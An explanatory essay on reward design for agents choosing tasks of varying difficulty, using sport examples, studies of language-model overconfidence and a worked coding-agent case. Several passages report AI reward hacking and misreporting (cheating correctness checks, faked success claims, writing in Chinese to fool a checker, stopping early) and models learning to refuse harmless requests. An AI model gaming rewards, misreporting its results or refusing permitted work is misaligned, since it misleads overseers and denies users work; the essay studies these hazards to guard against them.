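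Ilia Malinin led by about five points going into the free skate at the 2026 Olympics, planned seven quads, made errors and finished eighth. Extra points don't help a skater who would win without them, but errors can lose the title, so a leader may want a safer programme than the one with the highest expected score. Malinin's result doesn't prove that he chose badly, though. An excellent quad scores about 8 points more than an excellent triple, so replacing one clean quad with a triple could have erased his lead. A plan that wins nine times out of ten can still fail, and if pressure caused his errors, it could have caused errors in an easier programme too.

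The risk of injury gives athletes another reason to turn down a skill that the scoring formula favours. Suppose a gymnast practises a new vault 500 times and then performs it at five competitions. If one attempt in 5,000 causes a serious injury, the total risk is about 10%, nearly all of it from practice. The scoring formula counts only the five competition vaults. If the vault adds 0.4 points per competition, the gymnast gains 2 points, which may not be worth a one-in-ten chance of losing a season.

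Training time has a similar effect. If the gymnast could use the months needed to learn that vault to remove 0.5 points of deductions from other routines instead, the gymnast should keep the old vault. An analyst who sees only competition scores could mistake this for timidity. In all these cases, the athlete may judge the odds correctly and still depart from the calculated optimum, because the calculation omits some of the choice's drawbacks or possible benefits.

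### Language models and paid contracts

The evidence of misjudged chances is clearer for language models. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* offered models nine programming contracts, one after another. A model that accepted a contract earned $1 if it succeeded and lost $1 if it failed, so it should have accepted whenever its chance of success was above 50%. The researchers chose the contracts so that each model could do about half of them, so accepting everything would earn nothing on average, and perfect judgment would earn 50 cents per offer.

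Before deciding, each model estimated its chance of success. The models' decisions were roughly rational given these estimates. They fell short of the optimum mostly because the estimates were too high, which led the models to accept contracts they should have declined. This conclusion assumes that the stated estimates reflect what drives the decisions, and the estimates did predict the decisions well.

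Each model could see its earlier contracts and their results, which helped some models but not others. GPT-4.1 remained overconfident and its profit stayed near zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half the offers by the fifth contract, and its profit rose. It had become more selective, but no better at telling feasible contracts from infeasible ones. If a model accepts 65% of the contracts it can do and 35% of those it can't, it earns 15 cents per offer, compared with nothing if it accepts every offer.

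Risk aversion also helped by offsetting some of the overconfidence. A model that overestimates every chance of success by 20 percentage points, but accepts a contract only when its estimate is above 70%, accepts exactly the contracts on which its true chance is above 50%. Good decisions are therefore weak evidence that a model estimates its chances accurately. Correcting such a model's estimates without reducing its caution would make it turn down profitable work.

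When an agent chooses between two tasks instead of accepting or declining one, the form of its overconfidence can change which one it picks. Suppose an easy task has a reward of 1 and succeeds 80% of the time, and a hard one has a reward of 2 and succeeds 35% of the time. The easy task has the higher expected reward, 0.80 against 0.70. An agent that overestimates both chances of success by a fifth still prefers the easy task, by 0.96 to 0.84. An agent that adds 15 percentage points to both prefers the hard one, by 1.00 to 0.95. Adding the same amount to every estimate favours hard tasks because it is a larger proportional increase when the true chance is low.

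Working on a task didn't reliably improve the estimates either. In another experiment from the same study, ten models worked on about 500 real software problems and estimated their chances after every step. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident, because their confidence slowly rose even on problems they failed. An agent whose confidence rises this way would tend to continue with a task it should abandon. Models that reason before answering did no better than the others. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) also found systematic overconfidence in models judging their own success on tasks with many steps.

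The newest models in the contract experiment, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, date from 2025 and again ran without step-by-step reasoning, so current models may judge themselves better. But Claude was the only model family that showed a trend towards better estimates as general ability increased, so greater ability alone may not remove the problem.

### Choosing jobs in the Energy Society

In *The Energy Society*, Hansen, Tonini and colleagues (2026) let five small language models choose between jobs of different difficulty. Each job was a multiple-choice question. A right answer earned 200 units of energy on an easy job, 500 on a medium one and 800 on a hard one, and a wrong answer earned nothing. Models used energy for every token they generated and shut down when they ran out. If several models answered the same question correctly, they split the reward.

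If we ignore token costs and split rewards, a hard job earns a higher average reward than an easy one when its chance of success is more than 25% of the easy job's, and a higher average reward than a medium one when its chance is more than 62.5% of the medium job's. So a model that gets 90% of easy questions right earns more on average from hard questions if it gets more than 22.5% of them right.

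Each model was prompted to maximise its own energy in one condition and the group's total energy in the other. The table shows what share of the jobs the models attempted were hard. A third of the jobs on offer were hard.

| Setting | Hard jobs, competition | Hard jobs, cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 38.1% | 36.1% |
| Same token cost for all model sizes | 38.0% | 43.9% |
| No discussion between models | 20.0% | 22.5% |
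| No memory of earlier rounds | 56.6% | 58.3% |
| Half as many jobs on offer | 32.8% | 38.9% |
| Models can sabotage jobs | 38.2% | 47.7% |

The models chose more hard jobs under cooperation in five of the six settings. The pay was the same in both conditions, so the stated aim probably caused the difference. But the effect isn't dependable, because the gaps are mostly small and each setting had only five runs per condition. The direction also varied by model. Across all settings, cooperation raised the share of hard jobs by 4 to 18 percentage points for the three smallest models and lowered it by 7 to 8 for the two larger ones.

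The chance that other models would donate energy to revive one that had shut down is a possible reason for taking more risk under cooperation, but it can't explain the gap that remained when token costs were the same for all sizes. In that condition, no model shut down or donated, and the share of hard jobs was still 5.9 points higher under cooperation.

Taking harder jobs didn't always help the group. In the baseline, the model Nemotron-3-Nano-4B attempted more hard jobs under cooperation despite a low success rate on them, and it went from earning 13% more energy than it used to earning 9% less. Its aim had changed, but its choices served the new aim badly, so it had probably misjudged its chances of success as well.

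The results for the largest model, Qwen3.5-9B, show how much the best choice depends on success rates. With equal token costs and competition, it answered 56% of its medium questions and 34% of its hard ones correctly, earning an average of 280 and 272 energy per question. Answering every easy question correctly would have earned an average of only 200. Under cooperation, its success rates were 42% and 6%, so the averages fell to 210 and 48. It also chose easy jobs more often, which was reasonable at those rates but would have been a mistake at the rates it had under competition. Success rates varied widely between runs, so the model could hardly have predicted which job was best.

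Whether models could see earlier rounds affected their choices more than the stated aim did. Models that couldn't see them chose hard jobs 57% to 58% of the time, about 20 percentage points more than in the baseline. Hansen and colleagues think a record of past results helps models judge risk. That fits the contract experiment, in which some models became more selective after seeing themselves fail. The evidence here is less direct because the models didn't state their chances of success.

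Discussion had the opposite effect and led the models to choose more hard jobs. In the baseline, they recommended jobs to one another before choosing. Without that step, they used less energy and were less likely to shut down, so failing a job was less risky, yet only 20% to 23% of the jobs they chose were hard. The pay and the questions were the same, so the models must have chosen some of the hard jobs in the baseline because other models suggested them, not because they had calculated the expected reward.

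The contracts always paid $1 for success and the energy jobs always paid 200, 500 or 800, so these experiments show how models choose under one reward rule but not how their choices would change under another. Describing a new rule in the prompt may not be enough to find out. Su (2026), in *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, ran 240 trials with two models and found that incentive wording in the prompt had no detectable effect on success, whereas a policy that changed the resources each task received raised success on the hardest group of tasks from 60% to 100%. Those trials measured performance on assigned tasks, and the same wording might still affect which tasks a model chooses.

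## How to choose a combination rule and test it

A designer who has to write a reward can work through eight steps:

1. State the aim.
2. Estimate success curves for weak and strong agents.
3. Choose the combination rule.
4. Set its weight, or the zero point of the difficulty scale.
5. Decide what a failure should cost.
6. Calculate which task each agent would then choose.
7. Run a trial.
8. Revise whatever the trial shows to be wrong.

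Suppose a coding agent can choose its next job from four kinds: correcting a typo, fixing a bug, adding a feature or moving a database to a new system (a migration).

| Job | Difficulty | Chance of success | Difficulty × chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typo | 1 | 95% | 0.95 |
| Bug | 2 | 80% | 1.60 |
| Feature | 4 | 45% | 1.80 |
| Migration | 8 | 10% | 0.80 |

### The aim and the success curves

If failed attempts cost the company nothing and the difficulty numbers reflect what each job is worth, the company gets the most value from features. If it can tolerate failure in at most 30% of attempts, it should prefer bug fixes. If it wants the agent to learn, the success rate near 50% is a reason to favor features, but difficulty is a poor guide to what a task teaches. When *Socratic-SWE* compared rewards for choosing training tasks, aiming for 50% success did 1.60 points worse than rewarding relevance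 to the target skill, and rewarding hardness alone did 3.00 points worse. The designer should decide which job they want the agent to choose before looking at any formula, so that they have something to compare the calculation with.

Success rates have to be estimated from repeated attempts. METR runs each task six times per model, then uses both software and human reviewers to look for cheating. In the example, six attempts would be too few to tell whether a migration scores higher than a feature. Under difficulty × chance, it does once its chance of success passes 22.5%. But an agent whose true chance is 10% still has an 11% chance of succeeding at least twice in six attempts, an observed rate of at least 33%.

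The choice between bugs and features is even harder to predict. A feature needs a 40% chance of success to match a bug fix's expected reward, and telling 45% from 40% takes about 400 attempts. Because the two jobs are nearly tied, a small error in the estimate can switch the agent from bug fixes, which fail 20% of the time, to features, which fail 55% of the time.

A designer usually learns more from attempts at new tasks than from repeats of old ones. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data in which 83% of the sets of repeated runs either all passed or all failed. If the runs were independent, about 60% would have done so. An agent that can identify which features it can complete may therefore succeed on far more than 45% of those it chooses, like the GPT-5 agent in the opening section.

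Logs of past attempts are an easier source of data. In *Counterfactual Learning of New Adaptive Instructional Policies using Logged Data*, Girard, Minn and colleagues (2026) fitted success curves to four sets of tutoring records, one covering 100,000 students. They had to correct for dropout, because students who keep going are not a random sample of those who start. Agents' logs have a similar bias if only strong agents attempted the hard tasks.

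The designer also needs curves for weaker and stronger agents. Suppose that doubling an agent's skill raises its chance of success as much as halving the job's difficulty would. A strong agent, with twice the typical skill, would then succeed at the four jobs 99%, 95%, 80% and 45% of the time, and an agent with half the typical skill would succeed 80%, 45%, 10% and 1% of the time.

### The rule and its settings

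The table shows which job each agent would choose under five rules, with the agent's chance of success in brackets. The sum rule gives a reward of 0.12 per unit of difficulty for any attempt and adds 1 for success. The floor rule rewards only the kinds of job on which the agent's measured success rate is at least 70%.

| Rule | Weak agent | Typical agent | Strong agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty × success | Bug (45%) | Feature (45%) | Migration (45%) |
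| Sum, weight 0.12 | Migration (1%) | Typo (95%) | Migration (45%) |
| Difficulty cubed × success | Feature (10%) | Migration (10%) | Migration (45%) |
| Difficulty × success, 70% floor | Typo (80%) | Bug (80%) | Feature (80%) |
| Difficulty × success, minus 1 per failure | Typo (80%) | Bug (80%) | Migration (45%) |

The sum gives the worst results. At a weight of 0.12, both the weakest and the strongest agent choose migrations, while the typical agent corrects typos. The typical agent switches from typos to migrations when the weight passes 0.121, and no weight makes it choose bugs or features. A designer who prefers a sum can reward difficulty only when the agent succeeds. The typical agent then moves from typos to bugs at a weight of 0.23 and to features at 1.75, and never chooses migrations.

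Changing the exponent on difficulty in the product shifts the agent's choice more gradually. The typical agent chooses typos if the exponent is below 0.25, bugs from 0.25 to 0.83, features from 0.83 to 2.17, and migrations above that. Squaring difficulty would therefore leave it on features, while cubing difficulty would move it to migrations, which it fails nine times in ten.

Tests on one fixed task can make the weight seem unimportant. *Demystifying Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning for Upper Extremity Interaction* (2025) trained simulated arms on a reaction task and got 100% accuracy with any success bonus from 0.5 to 100, as long as the reward did not also penalise effort. Those agents could not choose between tasks, so the result doesn't rule out the kind of jump described above.

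The choice between adding and multiplying also matters more when cheating is easy. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) rewarded code for passing a correctness check and for how closely a second model judged it to resemble human work. In bug fixing, adding and multiplying the two scores gave similar results. In a number puzzle where models could easily cheat the correctness check, the second model detected the cheating, but cheating still earned a reward when the scores were added, though not when they were multiplied.

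A product needs a sensible zero point. Girard and colleagues reward a tutoring program with

success × (difficulty − difficulty of the easiest exercise)

so the easiest exercise on the list earns nothing. Under their success curve, the favoured exercise for a student of skill 0 has a success rate of 67% on one platform and 47% on another, only because the easiest exercise is further down the scale on the first. Adding one trivial exercise to a list would therefore make the program give everyone else easier work. On the first platform, the rule also favours exercises that a weak student (skill −2) solves 46% of the time and a strong one (skill +2) 78% of the time. A designer who wants weak students to succeed often should notice that before the trial.

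### What a failure should cost

A penalty for failure works like the fixed reward for failure described earlier, with the sign reversed. If each failure loses c points, a job with difficulty d and success probability p has an expected reward of p(d + c) − c, so the penalty changes the choice exactly as adding c to every difficulty would. The typical agent moves from features to bugs when c passes 0.57 and to typos when it passes 4.3. Above 19, even typos have a negative expected reward, so an agent that is allowed to decline work does best by declining everything. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a version of this in practice, where models trained with lopsided rewards learned to refuse harmless requests.

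Some designers remove the reward for a harmful attempt instead of subtracting a penalty. *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (2026) gives an agent zero reward if it does anything on a task's list of forbidden behaviours, such as rebooting a system. This deters an agent that would otherwise earn partial credit. It does little on a pass-or-fail migration that the agent expects to fail nine times out of ten, because those failures earn zero whether or not they damage the database. To make a harmful failure score lower than a harmless one, the designer has to set its reward below zero.

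Telling an agent the penalty for errors is not enough to make it choose well. *CATWAY* (2026), a paper on robots controlled by language models, cites studies in which doing so barely changed how often models held back, or moved them only part of the way to the best choice. It proposes a separate gate that decides before each action whether the robot should act.

When an action can't be undone, a hard limit on risk may be better than a penalty, but it can rule out many tasks. In *When Is Smaller Greener?* (2026), such a limit excluded every model from tool-using tasks longer than about nine steps. The paper recommends splitting long tasks into parts that someone can check separately. For example, if a migration splits into four independent parts, each as hard as a bug fix, the agent would get all four right on the first try in 41% of cases, and in 85% if it could retry each failed part once.

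The calculation should also include options the designer didn't intend, such as stopping early. *BlueLM-GUI Technical Report* (2026) trains phone-operating agents on the average of two scores: the share of necessary sub-goals reached, and the number of necessary sub-goals divided by the number of steps taken. On a task with ten necessary sub-goals, an agent that reaches all ten in 30 steps earns 0.67. An agent that reaches five in five steps and then stops earns 0.75 if the second score is capped at 1, and more if it isn't. Rewarding efficiency only on finished tasks would remove the incentive to stop early.

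### How wrong inputs change the choice

Suppose the company gives migrations a difficulty label of 20 instead of 8. Under difficulty × success, a migration earns an average reward of 2.0 and a feature earns 1.8, so the typical agent chooses migrations, even though it nearly always fails them. Any label above 18 has this effect.

A penalty for failure moves the agent's choice back from migrations, but it can move it too far. If every failure carries the same penalty, the agent switches directly from migrations to bugs when the penalty passes 0.57, because features become worse than bugs at the same point. If only failed migrations do harm and only they are penalized, any penalty above 0.22 returns the agent to features. Matching the penalty to the harm each job can do therefore preserves more of the intended choice than a flat penalty does. Correcting the label would be better still, if someone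 notices that it is wrong.

The agent can also misjudge its chances of success. With the correct label of 8, an agent that overestimates every chance by 25 percentage points (capped at 100%) sees features and migrations as equally good, and with a larger error it prefers migrations. Errors that large are realistic. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* asked three leading models of the time to judge patches on 100 software tasks, and their estimates were 34 to 55 points too high on average. Before starting work, Gemini 3 Pro put its chances at 99% on average, but it succeeded on only 22% of the tasks. An agent that expects to succeed nearly every time has no reason to choose any job but the hardest.

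Overconfidence also weakens the penalty for failure, because the agent expects to fail less often. If it overestimates every chance of success by 38 percentage points, the penalty has to reach 7.8, instead of 0.57, before it chooses bugs. With a penalty of 7.8, an agent with accurate estimates would choose only typos.

Correcting the estimates is better than raising the cost. Having the model look for bugs before judging a patch reduced its overestimate by up to 15 points, but raised the price of each check from $0.23 to $0.52. For GPT-5.2-Codex, a statistical correction of the ordinary estimates worked better. Neither approach helps an agent much to predict which tasks it will solve. In pairs of one task that a model later solved and one that it failed, the model had given the solved task the higher advance estimate only 53% to 64% of the time.

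Training may help more with that. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) rewarded an agent for stating confidence that matched its results. The agent learned to recognise earlier which tasks it would fail, without lowering its success rate. The clear results come from small models in two text-based environments, while a test on web shopping was inconclusive. Until such training is more reliable, a designer should base floors and limits on measured success at each level rather than on the agent's predictions.

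### What to watch in a trial

A trial should give agents the same list of tasks under the old and new rules and record every choice, including refusals, because different choices can produce similar averages. For example, if half the agents correct typos and half attempt migrations, the average difficulty is 4.5 and the failure rate is 47.5%. If all of them build features, the figures are 4 and 55%.

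| Sign | Likely meaning | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts cluster at both ends of the difficulty scale | The rule pushes agents to extremes | Compare weak and strong agents |
| Execution at one level is better than the curve predicts | Agents pick the easy tasks within that level, or have found a loophole | Assign random tasks from that level |
| Execution at one level is worse than predicted | The curve came from stronger agents or easier tasks | Measure that level again |
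| Failures are much more common than calculated | Failure is too cheap, or agents overrate their chances | Ask for estimates before each attempt |
| Failures are rare and refusals common | Failure is too expensive | Lower the cost for some agents |
| One kind of task dominates | Its difficulty value is too high | Compare its value with its measured failure rate |
| Delivered difficulty falls short of declared difficulty | Agents overclaim, or plan more than they can do | Audit a random sample |
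| Reward rises while a separate test score falls | Agents are exploiting the reward | Look at each part of the reward |

Repetition needs a second test, because an agent can repeat a task for good reasons. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026), five models and 175 people chose which of six potions to learn to brew. People chose the easier, two-ingredient potions 61% of the time and repeated their previous choice 54% of the time. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3 32B chose easy potions more often than people did, and most models repeated their previous choice more often.

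GPT-5 and Qwen3 32B also succeeded more often than people while they could choose, then did markedly worse on a surprise test of all six potions. They had mostly been repeating recipes they already knew. A designer who wants broad skill should add a test like this, because success on self-chosen tasks can't reveal the gap. Molinaro and colleagues also measure spread with entropy,

H = −Σ f × ln f

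where f is the share of choices that went to each goal. People averaged 1.67, about the same as an even choice among 5.3 of the six potions.

A reward that uses a product or a gate still needs a trial, because the agent may respond to something nobody thought to include in a calculation. *What Makes a Medical Checker Trainable?* (2026) multiplied a reward for correct medical answers by a score from an automatic checker, so that a well-supported wrong answer would earn nothing. In one version, the model began writing 64.4% of its answers in Chinese, although all its training data were in English, apparently because the checker found fewer contradictions in Chinese text.

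Su's guidance for long-lived personal agents is useful for addressing the gap between declared and delivered difficulty, although in that setting the owner supplies the tasks. Su recommends paying bonuses only for verified results and choosing audits at random, since an agent can work around predictable ones. In Su's simulation, a bonus for claimed success left real success at about 55%, and a third of the claims were false with or without the bonus.

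Hard tasks need more audits. If a faked pass earns the difficulty d and getting caught costs c instead, faking stops paying when the share of passes audited exceeds

d / (d + c)

With a penalty of 2 for getting caught, that means auditing a third of typos but 80% of migrations. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) similarly allows more frequent audits for harder tasks, but notes that checking them may also cost more. If the penalty scaled with difficulty, to 2 × d, an audit rate just above a third would be enough for every job.

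Su also suggests changing one setting by 25% for a random share of tasks. In the example, raising the sum's weight from 0.12 to 0.15 makes the typical agent switch from typos to migrations, while raising every difficulty by 25% under the product doesn't change its choice. A large response to a small change is a warning that the rule is close to a point where the agent's choice jumps.

People usually run trials of AI training too briefly and with too little data. *What Broke & Why* describes a search agent whose reward, a weighted sum, stayed near 0.50 while the share of correct answers fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. The book recommends logging each part of the reward separately and judging progress on tasks outside the training set. An accuracy near 50% is uncertain by about 16 points either way with 36 test questions, and by about 4 points with 500. If results from training runs under the same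 rule have a standard deviation of 5 points, detecting a 5-point difference between two rules takes about 16 runs of each. In the book's runs, scores lagged behind real changes by 50 to 100 training steps, so a trial that stops at the first flat stretch may miss the effect.

### Revising the rule

When the trial goes wrong, the designer can change the formula or add a restriction.

| Remedy | What it prevents | What it costs |
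|---|---|---|
| Cap on the difficulty that counts | Reckless attempts at hard or overvalued tasks | Strong agents stop at the cap |
| Floor on the success rate | Attempts that mostly fail | No reward for practising hard tasks |
| Limit on repeats | One overvalued task crowding out the rest | Agents must do some jobs they are worse at |
| Separate graders | Difficulty leaking into the execution mark | A second grader for every attempt |
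| Assigned tasks | Agents seeking out whatever the rule overpays | Someone must know each agent's skill |
| Two scores instead of one | An arbitrary weight hidden in the total | No single ranking |

A cap is the simplest protection against a bad label. If no job counts for more than 4, a migration is worth at most 0.40 to the typical agent, however high its label. But the cap also makes the strong agent prefer features (worth 3.20) to migrations (worth 1.80), even though it could complete 45% of migrations.

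A minimum success rate has to apply to each kind of job separately. If it applies to the agent's whole record, the typical agent can attempt one migration for every six bug fixes and still succeed 70% of the time overall.

Limiting how often the agent can repeat one kind of job reduces the damage from a wrong label, even if nobody notices the error. Suppose the agent does four jobs and may do at most two of one kind. If migrations are wrongly labelled 20, the limit makes it attempt two migrations and two features instead of four migrations, which raises the true value of its work from 3.2 to 5.2. If the labels are correct, the limit makes it do two features and two bug fixes instead of four features, which lowers the value only from 7.2 to 6.8.

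Separate graders don't help if the execution grader can still guess the difficulty from the attempt, as gymnastics judges can.

Many AI developers avoid the choice problem by assigning the tasks. *GenEnv* (2025) rewards a task generator according to how close the agent's success rate s comes to a target α:

exp(−β(s − α)²)

Here β sets how quickly the reward falls with distance from the target. GenEnv aims for 50%, but a designer who wants fewer failures could set α to 80% without any combination rule. *DAEDALUS* (2026) guides a task-writing model with lists of earlier tasks that were too easy or too hard, and requires new tasks to read like requests from a real person rather than contrived puzzles.

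Reporting difficulty and execution as separate scores leaves the trade-off to whoever uses the results. In the example, the two scores don't determine which job is best, because each harder job has a lower success rate. Separate scores are better suited to comparing agents publicly than to training them, since the learning method usually needs a single number.

World Aquatics roughly follows the eight steps when it revises its artistic swimming scoring. It compares its target shares with the past season's results and tests new factors on both high-difficulty and low-difficulty routines. For 2026 it adjusted the weight of figures, the set movements that young swimmers perform for separate marks, to keep them at 40% of the total in youth events. Coaches had not been training figures because figures had too little effect on results, and officials thought this was harming swimmers' development.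 For swimmers aged 12 and under, World Aquatics recommended no change until it had collected more data.
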